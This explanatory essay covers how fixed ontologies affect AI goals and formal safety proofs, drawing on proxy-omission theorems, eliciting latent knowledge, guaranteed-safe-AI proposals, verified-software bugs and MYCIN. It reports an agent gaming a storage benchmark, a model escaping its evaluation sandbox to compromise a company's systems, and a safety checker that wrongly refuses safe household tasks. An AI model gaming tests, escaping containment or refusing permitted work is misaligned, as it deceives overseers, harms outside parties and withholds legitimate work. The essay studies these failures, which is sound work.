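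A fixed, hand-written ontology solves the representation problem, since its designers know where "carbon" is represented, but it makes an unknown substrate more dangerous. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of the indivisible atoms of physics around 1900 and counts the diamonds in each. Our universe is not among them, so realizability fails. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining explanation is that it lives in a simulation run on an enormous computer made of classical atoms. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer. Arbital does not predict what this would look like from within our universe.

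The entry also describes an agent that would behave the same way because its goals, rather than its beliefs, are limited. This agent believes in quarks but assigns the same utility to every universe that contains them. Nothing it does in such a universe matters to it, so it acts only for the sake of the improbable universes made of classical atoms.

A sensible agent would decide that "carbon" had always meant nuclei with six protons. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it. Rebinding also involves choices that the old definition didn't settle, such as whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts towards diamond. That choice hardly matters, but the same problem arises with "person". Someone who valued whole human minds and then learns that minds have parts must decide how much to care about a chimpanzee, which has some of those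 parts. The agent could ask its programmers, but "programmer" is also a term in its old ontology, so the agent may no longer know what the word refers to.

These problems can arise without a revolution in physics. A realistic agent would use several levels of description, such as wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry. According to Arbital, such an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it found new physics, and that change alone could break a goal tied to the old representation.

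### Freezing only the vocabulary of value

A natural compromise is to let the agent's world model grow and fix only the terms in which it assigns value, rather than its whole ontology. The agent could learn quantum mechanics, but it would have to evaluate every outcome using its original concepts.

The compromise still needs de Blanc's φ, since the agent has to translate each new state into the frozen terms before it can value it. Someone has to write that translation or train a system to produce it, and it has to change whenever the world model does. If "infection" keeps its utility but the translation starts applying the term to different patients, the agent's goal has changed even though its vocabulary is frozen. An agent that searches hard for high scores may also find states that score well only because the translation misclassifies them.

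A perfect translation would leave another problem. For any two states s and s′,

if φ(s) = φ(s′), then U(φ(s)) = U(φ(s′)).

Two outcomes with the same description in the old terms have the same value, even if they differ in other ways. A system with frozen values could predict that Dev will die of carbon monoxide poisoning, but it would translate both his death and his recovery as "patient with none of the five conditions" and value them equally.

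### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why an indifferent agent may not leave Dev alone. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the agent's goal, called the proxy, includes only some of them. Both the person's utility U and the proxy are continuous and strictly increase with every attribute they include. Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, below which it can't fall. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once resources run out, the agent can increase one attribute only by decreasing another.

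Their first theorem says that if the agent's optimization settles at a state s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k.

The proof is by contradiction. If the agent settled in a state where an omitted attribute was above its floor, it could still improve its score by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. It would therefore not have settled in that state.

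Suppose a person has a budget of 12 to spend on three goods, and her utility is the sum of the square roots of the amounts spent on each. An equal split gives √4 + √4 + √4 = 6, the best possible result. If an agent spends the budget for her but its goal omits the third good, it spends 6 on each of the other two, and her utility is √6 + √6 + 0 ≈ 4.90. By the agent's own measure, which counts only the first two goods, this is an improvement on the equal split, from 4 to 4.90.

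Whether the person is worse off depends on where she started. If she began with an equal split, she loses 1.10 in utility, but if she began with one unit of each good and the rest of the budget unspent, the agent has raised her utility from 3 to 4.90. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the state the agent reaches need not be bad. The loss in this example is also limited, because no good can fall below zero.

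Their second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. For every u, the possible states in which the person's utility is at least u must form a compact set, which here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u. If this condition holds, then for any utility level, optimizing any such incomplete proxy will reduce the person's utility to that level or lower, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Without compactness, there is no such guarantee.

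The effect of the floor is clear if the budget stays at 12 but the third good can go into debt, and each good contributes 1 − e⁻ˣ to utility, where x is its amount. An equal split then gives a utility of about 2.95. If the agent omits the third good, utility is about 2.0 with a floor of 0, about −145 with a floor of −5, and about −22,000 with a floor of −10. The agent takes the extra units even though it gains almost nothing from them. If every unit of every good were worth 1, total utility would be 12 however the agent spent the budget, and leaving out a good would not reduce it.

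Applied to the emergency department, the theorem suggests that a system scored only on three emergencies will take staff away from Dev and everyone like him, rather than merely overlook them, as long as more staff would make emergency treatment even slightly faster. If extra staff made no difference to the emergencies, the proxy would no longer strictly increase and the theorem would not apply. Real departments probably fall somewhere in between. The conference meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) reported a similar concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

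Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies. One is to require the agent to keep every omitted attribute at its present level, in which case a suitable proxy can only improve the person's utility. They accept that this is hard when the omitted attributes are many and unknown, since the agent must protect attributes its goal doesn't mention. Another is for people to keep changing the proxy so that it always lists the attributes that currently matter most at the margin. This can steadily improve their utility if the agent changes the world slowly enough and reduces an omitted attribute only when a proxy attribute benefits.

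Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, even when the goal lists very few goods. Suppose the three goods start at 10, 1 and 1, for a utility of 5.16 under the square-root rule. The person tells the agent to balance the first two goods and leave the third alone, which produces 5.5, 5.5 and 1 and raises utility to 5.69. She then has it balance the first and third, which raises utility to 5.95, and further rounds bring it close to the maximum of 6. The goal never mentions more than two goods, but utility keeps rising because someone who cares about all three keeps revising the goal. This favours a vocabulary that stays fixed while the system runs and that people revise often, over one frozen permanently.

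A complete list would not make a goal safe either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses goals that reward a means as if it were valuable in itself. In its main example, even a small reward for the means can make staying there forever the best-scoring policy. Reaching the true goal earns a much larger reward, but the agent must then go through a long stretch without any, which lowers its average score. A triage system given a small reward for keeping beds free might likewise learn to leave them empty.

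### Will a better model still contain the old concepts?

All of this would matter less if any good model of the world had to contain the concepts people use. This is the hope behind the natural abstractions hypothesis, that the structure of the world favours certain summaries and many kinds of minds will find them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a precise version. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. The question is when Alice can be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

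Both agents' latents must satisfy mediation, which means that the latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Alice gets her guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Redundancy is necessary because Bob might use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's concept must be recoverable from each. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring either of two separate regions reveals the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one region give no further information about the other.

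The result still holds when there are small errors. Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone flipping a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The two batches usually have the same median, so either one nearly determines it, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that an agent who thinks only in terms of the coin's bias can work out the median with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

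This helps de Blanc's agent with the thermostat goal, because if temperature is a natural latent, any later theory that explains the same observations contains enough information to compute it. But the guarantee covers only the predictions that both theories share, and the corridor theories differ on some. For example, three moves right from the left end bring the agent to the right end in the old corridor but not in the new one. Some pairs of observables also have no natural latent. And Alice can know that her concept is some function of Bob's without knowing which function, so the problem of unknown representation remains.

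Eisenstat's 2025 paper *Condensation* offers a rival theory. According to the summary in *elementary condensation*, the paper shows that any two agents who divide up the same data well enough will agree on its concepts. *The Plan*, a 2025 update on the natural abstractions work, argues that, to the extent abstraction is natural, researchers can learn about it by checking how their mathematics applies to many ordinary physical systems.

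Artificial neural networks provide another test. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the evidence was an artefact. Common similarity scores rise with the width of the networks, even if they are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep networks because more layers give more chances of a high score by luck.

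To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing between the two networks' inputs and measured how much similarity appeared by chance. After this correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched on which items were each other's nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which leaves the contrast open to interpretation.

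Agreement about which concepts are similar is useful but probably not enough to define a goal. Two models could both represent sepsis as more similar to a severe infection than to a fracture, and still classify different cases as emergencies. The networks in such studies also learn mostly from photographs and text that people produced, which may be why they share human concepts.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, accepts the convergence but compares it to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins. Both animals evolved to swim fast, but their shape also depends on having a spine, and squid hunt in the same water with completely different bodies. Shared concepts might likewise depend on shared training and design. The essay's main example is an image classifier that recognizes apples in natural photographs as well as people do, but confidently labels an apple a toaster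 when someone deliberately adds a barely visible pattern. Classifiers trained to give consistent answers at several resolutions were much harder to fool. To make them mistake a cloud for a mountain, an attacker had to draw something that people also find mountain-like.

One commenter replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save resources, are nearly universal, but still guessed that "good", as humans know it, is not a natural abstraction. According to *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, advanced systems will probably replace theoretical concepts, as physicists have done repeatedly, but keep everyday categories such as dogs, since there may be no better way to predict what people call a dog than to use the features people use. Even if every mind shares a concept, an agent's goals need not include it, so an agent can understand "suffering" perfectly and not care about it.

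### When one concept splits into several

The researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when features that occurred together in an old model no longer do in a new one. Suppose every patient the triage nurses recorded under "infection" had both a fever and a contagious illness. Then a patient arrives with heatstroke, which causes a fever but isn't contagious. The old records fit "has a fever" and "is contagious" equally well, so they can't show which of the two the goal was about.

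A more modest way to handle an ontological crisis is for the agent to notice that a term has split and then act cautiously or ask someone, rather than use a formula to translate every goal. This is difficult because almost every new case differs from the old ones in some respect, and the agent must know which differences matter. A diamond's owner would not mind if a machine turned it into its mirror image. But if a surgical robot did the same to every molecule in a dog's body, the dog would look healthy and then starve, because it could no longer digest ordinary food. The geometric change is the same in both cases, so to flag only the second, a system has to know what people value about diamonds and dogs.

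### Asking a model what it knows

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, posed the research problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is how to get truthful answers from a model whose internal representation is unknown. In the center's example, a system guards a diamond in a vault, and a predictor has learned to forecast what the cameras will show. A thief might fool the cameras, but the predictor's internal state might still reflect the theft. The aim is to train a second component, the reporter, to read that state and truthfully answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

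People can label training examples only when they can tell what happened. On those examples, a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge gives the same answers as one that predicts what a human viewer would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera footage misleads people, which is when the answer matters. Restricting the reporter to a short list of permitted answers doesn't help, since both reporters output only "yes" or "no".

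*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method for describing a language model's internal activity in ordinary language, without relying on explanations that people have labelled as correct. This would let a goal or a safety check refer to concepts that no programmer had located by hand. But even when a description closely tracks the model's internal state, a word like "diamond" can mean something different in it than it does to readers, especially for states unlike any they have seen.

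Some researchers suspect that no fully automatic solution can come with a safety guarantee. Suppose a method learns from cases that people can label, never answers "yes" wrongly, and always answers "yes" correctly in at least one case outside its training data. People could add that case to the training data and run the method again. If they could keep doing this, the method would eventually settle every case, including strange ones in which people would first have to decide what they want "diamond" or "healthy" to mean. That decision depends on their values, but the original data contained only answers to factual questions, so the method would have had no source for the information about values.

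Its proponents concede that they have no formal proof. Critics add that repetition can't add information, so the process would stop at whatever the first set of labels already implied. The argument also relies on a guarantee without exceptions. If each new answer were 99% reliable and the errors were independent, the chance of 100 correct answers in a row would be only about 37%, and people would have good reason to stop early.

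The most practical objection is that a reporter doesn't need to settle every case. It could answer "unclear" whenever a concept stops applying, and a planner could then choose only actions that leave the diamond clearly safe. That might work for a vault, where the planner has some control over which situations arise. But the triage nurse can't choose her patients, so she has to act on the unclear cases too.

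## Formal proofs: what a guarantee covers when its model omits something

A planner that takes only clearly safe actions needs a way to establish that an action is clearly safe, and the strictest way is a formal proof. Such a proof is about a model of the world. Let W be the set of behaviours that can really occur, M the set that the world model allows, and S the set that the specification accepts. The verifier shows that

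M ⊆ S,

which means that every behaviour in the model is acceptable. What people want to know is whether W ⊆ S. That follows only if W ⊆ M, so that the model allows everything that can really happen, and no step of the proof establishes this. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that a model can be accurate today and fail tomorrow.

A fixed ontology limits what the model M can contain. If something outside the ontology turns up, M either omits it or represents it as something else, and the proof remains valid in both cases.

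### The guaranteed safe AI programme

Dalrymple and colleagues want to build AI systems around proofs of this kind. For a warehouse robot, the world model describes where the robot, people and forklifts can be, and how each can move after every command. The specification requires that the robot never hit a person or a forklift. The verifier returns either a proof that the robot meets this specification or an upper limit on the probability that it violates it. Without a world model, the verifier could check only how outputs depend on inputs, for example that the robot brakes whenever its sensor reports a person, but not whether the person stays unhurt.

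The proposal's condition is demanding because the world model should include all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. If feasible, it should also over-approximate them, which means making M deliberately larger than W seems to be so that errors are on the safe side. The model can still be incomplete in other respects, and its predictions can be vague.

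Vagueness can help in a model of human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest giving the model a set of actions a person might take and requiring the verifier to check every one. The warehouse model might allow a person to walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second, without predicting which direction she will choose.

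This makes W ⊆ M more plausible, but someone still has to decide which effects are relevant, and a designer can't include an effect she has never thought of. The top level of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models requires a specification to hold in every possible world. M then omits nothing, but few useful specifications would pass. The next level down consists of models that engineers have verified against the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply.

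They also show how doubt about the model weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the robot makes ten decisions a second and ε is one in a thousand. After 100 seconds, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 37%. Guaranteeing 99% for a million decisions, or about 28 hours, would require an ε of about one in 100 million. The true probability of safety may be much higher than the guaranteed one, since many errors in a model do no harm. But the proof doesn't provide a value for ε, so people have to estimate how often something outside the model will matter. They face much the same difficulty as the food inspector who had to put numbers on "something else".

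Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty. Second, an AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The third reply seems right, but the second doesn't cover ordinary accidents, because a robot can hurt someone without predicting anything accurately.

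The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched. In a November 2025 interview (ARIA, 2025), the programme's leadership described cancelling the selection of a team for its machine-learning branch. The programme also widened its tooling branch from the control of physical systems to the verification of software and hardware. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents would use to produce formally verified artifacts. According to the programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the main application is now cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become a technical advisor. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI. The change also moves the work towards systems that people designed, for which a nearly complete model is more realistic than for a warehouse.

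### The rising moon

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack. The reported certainty was 99.9%, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The radar had detected its own signals reflecting off the rising moon, a possibility its designers had not anticipated. Smith recounts in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that the people assessing the threat doubted the alarm because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

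Smith argues that a proof that the program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Designers begin with a model of the problem, which has to ignore most of the world to be usable. For example, a traffic light may be designed to detect vehicles by their metal, so a bicycle with too little iron can fail to trigger it. The designers then write both the specification and the program in the model's terms. A proof of correctness shows that the two agree, which Smith would rather call "relative consistency". But the program acts on the real world. If the model omits the moon, so does the specification, and a program that mistakes the moon for missiles can still satisfy the specification.

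The specification can also fail to express what people want. Smith imagines a program that factors a number C, with the specification A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. If the programmer then adds that neither factor may be 1, the program could still return −1 and −14.

Smith thinks simulations don't solve the problem, because their builders base them on the same kinds of models. He trusts long experience of real use more, but a missile defence system can't safely acquire it, and he suggests slowing weapons systems down to leave time for judgement. He accepts that people also reason from partial models. But at Thule they could consider where Khrushchev was, which had nothing to do with radar, and a program with a fixed ontology could not have added that fact to its reasoning.

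Peter Ladkin, in a critical discussion of the essay, reads Smith as holding that reliance on a model rules out rigorous verification altogether. Smith's position is milder in places. He calls proofs very useful because writing one forces designers to spell out their model, and they often find bugs in the process. Oreskes et al. (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation* that only purely formal structures can be shown to be closed systems, but that a model of an open system may contain closed mathematical parts that people can verify.

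### The requirement gap and the model gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives names to Smith's two problems. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they have written down, as in the factors of 14 example. The model gap is the difference between the real conditions and those in the model, as in the moon example. A sound proof closes neither gap, but it does rule out the remaining kind of failure, in which a program breaks its written requirements under the modelled conditions and the tests miss it.

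One of their examples is a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. An AI agent asked to make it faster produced a version that had six times the throughput and passed every correctness test. The new version didn't store the values. The benchmark generated them in a predictable way, so the program kept only the starting number and recalculated the values from it. There was no requirement that the store keep whatever value a user supplies, and the modelled conditions included only predictable values. Testing with unpredictable values would narrow the model gap, but the requirement would still be missing.

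Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify either gap as closed in an open, changing world. Certifying the model gap as closed would require showing that M omits nothing important, which reasoning inside M can't do. Adding the missing detail gives a larger model, which raises the same question. They allow exceptions for bounded problems. An 8-bit adder has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so people can specify and check every sum. Even then, the proof covers only the sums, not whether the chip overheats.

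Capable agents make omissions more dangerous because they search for whatever scores well. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test exploited a previously unknown flaw in its sandbox, the software the evaluation relied on to isolate it. While looking for the test's solutions, it reached the internet and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An estimate of ε from past failures could therefore be far too low for an agent that benefits when the formal model is wrong.

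Krentsel and colleagues recommend monitors that check the important assumptions while the system runs, with a planned response to each alarm, such as returning to an earlier version. They warn that monitors derived from the same requirements and model can share the omissions in those sources. Additional reviewers who work from the same documents have the same weakness.

### Where bugs turned up in verified software

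Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for these failures in practice. They studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers and come with machine-checked proofs. The team read the code and specifications, checked whether a bug in one system also appeared in the others, and built tests that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced operating-system errors. They found 16 bugs:

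| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Chapar applied a duplicated packet twice, so an old value could replace a newer one. |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require a repeated request to take effect only once. |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report success after the prover had crashed. |
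| Distributed protocols | 0 | None found. |

The Chapar bug clearly resulted from a gap in the model. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated through UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The function's logic was sound, but the proof did not cover memory use.

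To demonstrate the IronFleet omission, the team changed seven lines of code to disable the protection against repeated requests, and the weakened program still passed verification. The team understood linearizability, the property named in the specification, to include that protection. The developers did not consider the result a bug because they understood the term more narrowly.

The zero in the last row is good evidence for formal proof. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs, including protocol bugs, and such protocols are hard to implement. In four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs among reports from one year. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. They also caution that three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and that they concentrated on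 source code and specifications, so they may have missed problems elsewhere.

Most of the bugs were in interface components, which typically had only a few hundred lines of code. The team's testing toolkit focused on those components and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. This is encouraging for systems with a small, well-documented boundary with the world. Engineers can list the ways a network might mishandle packets, such as losing, repeating or reordering them, but they have no such list of what can happen in a warehouse.

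### A robot that meets something it has no word for

Suppose the verifier has proved that the warehouse robot never hits a person or a forklift, and the robot approaches a stepladder with a worker standing near the top, above the sensor's view. If the software discards shapes that are neither people nor forklifts and makes a closed-world assumption, it treats the aisle as empty. The robot drives on and knocks the ladder over, and the worker falls. The proof is still valid, since the robot hit neither a person nor a forklift. Anything the specification leaves out is unprotected, as with a goal that omits an attribute.

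If the software must choose one of its two labels instead, it may call the ladder a forklift. The robot then brakes, but it may also expect the ladder to drive away. (A self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, had similar trouble classifying a woman pushing a bicycle in 2018.)

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a related failure. A delivery robot trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a rarely used shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts also use it, and the robot has never seen them there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark the route as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it. This would help in unfamiliar places, but not with the ladder, which is standing in a familiar aisle.

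A more cautious proof doesn't need the labels at all. It treats any occupied space as an obstacle that might move towards the robot. Let v be the robot's speed, t its reaction time, a its braking deceleration and u the greatest speed at which an obstacle can approach. To be at rest before anything touches it, the robot must start to react at a distance of at least

d = vt + v²/(2a) + u(t + v/a).

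The first two terms are the distance the robot covers while reacting and braking, and the last is the distance the obstacle covers in that time. With a speed of 2 metres per second, a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the distances are:

| What the obstacle might do | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Stay still | 2 metres |
| Approach at walking speed, 1.5 metres per second | 4.25 metres |
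| Approach at forklift speed, 3 metres per second | 6.5 metres |

A robot that allows 6.5 metres for everything will stop well short of the ladder, a dog, or a machine nobody has invented yet. But it must also keep its distance from shelves. Even when the robot is crawling, the formula requires 1.5 metres, because an obstacle moving at forklift speed covers that distance during the robot's reaction time. In an aisle three metres wide, the robot is always closer than that to a shelf, so it is provably safe but can never move to deliver anything.

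Engineers can make the robot useful again by exempting shelves, which they know don't move. But the exemption reintroduces a category, so the software might mistake something else for a shelf. A reasonable compromise is to exempt only what appears on a fixed map and treat everything else as a possible forklift. The robot would then stop for every stray carton until someone moved the carton or added it to the map. How much this slows the work depends on how tidy the warehouse is, and engineers can't learn that from the proof.

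"Occupied space" is also an ontology, though a very broad one. A patch of oil may not register as an obstacle, but if it cuts the robot's braking to 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 5 metres instead of 2 to stop for a stationary object. A monitor that measured braking could detect this, provided someone had recognized the floor's grip as an assumption. The specification also leaves things out, so a robot that stops in front of a fire exit still fully satisfies it.

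### Letting the checker answer "unknown"

A checker can ask for more information about an unidentified object rather than ignore it or stop. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* argues that household robots need this option, and that classical planning languages, which use the closed-world assumption, don't suit a robot with incomplete perception. If a rule forbids metal in a running microwave and the robot can't tell what a bowl is made of, a closed-world checker would approve a plan to microwave the bowl. The paper's checker uses the open-world assumption and classifies each plan as safe, unsafe or unknown. If a plan's safety is unknown, the system asks the user and adds the reply to its knowledge. If a plan is unsafe, the checker sends the language model an explanation taken from the logical proof so the model can repair the plan.

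The researchers tested this on SafeAgentBench, a set of safe and unsafe household tasks:

| Version | Hazardous actions | Goals achieved | Safe tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reasoning step by step, no checker | 9.8% | 59.1% | 14.4% |
| Checker that only rejects plans | 0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| Checker that explains its rejections | 0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

When the planner learns only that its plan has failed, it gives up on a third of the safe tasks. Explanations reduce that loss considerably, but the full system still refuses more safe tasks than the unchecked model does.

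The zero hazard rates depend on favourable conditions. The researchers gave the checker a scene description that people had verified by hand, whereas their own vision system was 76.3% accurate in a separate test. With a weaker planner, Qwen-72B, 1.3% of plans were still hazardous despite the checker. The rules mattered even more. The full system combined handwritten rules with rules that a language model drafted from safety documents and an expert approved. With only one of these sources, the rate of hazardous actions was 1.0% in one version and 11.0% in the other, and the higher rate is no better than having no checker.

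The open-world assumption helps with missing facts about things the ontology can describe. When the researchers gave the checker contradictory or uncertain facts, such as an object recorded as both plastic and metal, it stopped to ask a question every time. But it can't ask about a property its ontology has no term for, and the paper acknowledges that the system gives no protection from risks outside its rules. A warehouse checker built this way could ask whether someone is standing on a ladder only if its ontology could describe that.

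People can extend the rules between versions, and language models make that faster. The drafting process produced 92 approved rules in two days, including some on food safety and chemical hazards, which the benchmark's kitchen tasks did not cover. While the system is running, an "unknown" is useful only if someone has time to resolve it. A household robot can usually wait for its owner, but a ballistic missile takes only about 30 minutes to arrive, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

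## Deployed expert systems: from MYCIN to Cyc

We need practical records, rather than theorems, to learn how often a working system meets something outside its vocabulary. The longest such record comes from the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which worked the same way as the triage program but had hundreds or thousands of rules. The best documented of these systems is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built to advise physicians on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis.

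### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN's knowledge consists of if-then rules, most of them with a number attached. In plain English, one of the published rules for identifying bacteria is:

IF the organism is Gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it grows without oxygen,
THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The Gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a specialist's estimate of how strongly the findings support the conclusion, where 1 means certainty.

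The program works backwards from what it needs. To identify an organism, it collects the rules that conclude something about identity, then looks for the facts those rules mention. If no other rule can supply a fact, it asks the physician. Suppose she enters that the stain is certainly negative, that the shape is a rod with certainty 0.8, and that the organism grows without oxygen with certainty 0.9. MYCIN treats conditions joined by "and" as only as certain as the weakest of them, so it takes 0.8 and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

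0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

Another rule also points to *Bacteroides*, with a factor of 0.7, if the patient has a bloodstream infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut. If all of that is certain, MYCIN combines the two results x and y by letting the second close part of the gap that the first left below 1:

x + y(1 − x) = 0.48 + 0.7 × 0.52 ≈ 0.84.

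The program then chooses drugs to cover the likely organisms. A physician who doubts the advice can ask to see the rules that produced it, which is the readability people want from a fixed ontology.

Certainty factors are not probabilities, so they need not add up to 1 across organisms. MYCIN can therefore finish with weak evidence for every organism on its list, which is a sign that the real cause may not be listed. Bayes' rule would remove this sign by rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. But if an unlisted organism happened to share these features with *Bacteroides*, MYCIN would still give *Bacteroides* a certainty factor of 0.84.

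### The 1979 evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with physicians on ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked the cases from hospital records and included at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN and the physicians had to choose drugs before anyone had identified the cause.

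Each case had ten prescriptions. One came from MYCIN and one was the treatment the patient had received. The other eight came from five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student, all working from the same written summary as the program. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

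| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
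| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but its lead of two ratings over the best specialist is too small to rank them on ten cases. The result suggests that MYCIN performed about as well as the specialists. Because the judges did not know which advice was MYCIN's, this is more convincing than an earlier test on blood infections, in which the judges did know and disagreed among themselves about the best treatment.

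The closed list seems to have helped. Five of the seven missed causes in the study involved a single case of tuberculous meningitis, for which people prescribed either no drugs or drugs that don't work against tuberculosis. One clue was that the patient's headache and other neurological symptoms had lasted a week before admission. Yu and colleagues cite a physicians' maxim that one has to think of a disease to recognize it. A program checks for every disease on its list each time, however rare, which a tired doctor may not do.

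MYCIN also prescribed few drugs. The physicians who had treated the patients gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Extra drugs can cause side effects, but they also protect a patient whose doctor has guessed wrong. MYCIN prescribed penicillin in all three cases in which it failed to win over most of the judges, and at least half of the judges in those cases wanted a combination of drugs.

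The study doesn't show what MYCIN would do outside its domain, because every patient had infectious meningitis. Someone with medical training had also read the charts and decided what was worth mentioning in the summaries.

### Cholera, and a car with measles

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, discussed the same program in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). He called such systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually don't detect their own limits.

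McCarthy defined MYCIN's ontology as the entities that its variables range over. It includes bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Even patients are missing in a sense. The program collects many facts about the current patient, but no variable can stand for "a patient", so it never compares two people's infections. McCarthy thought this would make it difficult to modify MYCIN to learn from experience.

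He described two ways a case can fall outside that ontology. Scientists identified the cause of Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished. A physician who types in the name of a new bacterium like this one gets the reply "unrecognized response", which is unhelpful but at least shows her that the program can't handle the case.

Cholera is a worse case because MYCIN has a term for the bacterium. The program recommends only two weeks of tetracycline for a patient who has it in his intestines. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended, because cholera causes rapid fluid loss. In *Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), another part of the same lecture, McCarthy explains that the antibiotic and the damaged intestine are acting at the same time. The AI systems he knew of described an event by the new situation it leads to,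 which gave them no convenient way to represent two simultaneous processes whose outcome depends on which finishes first.

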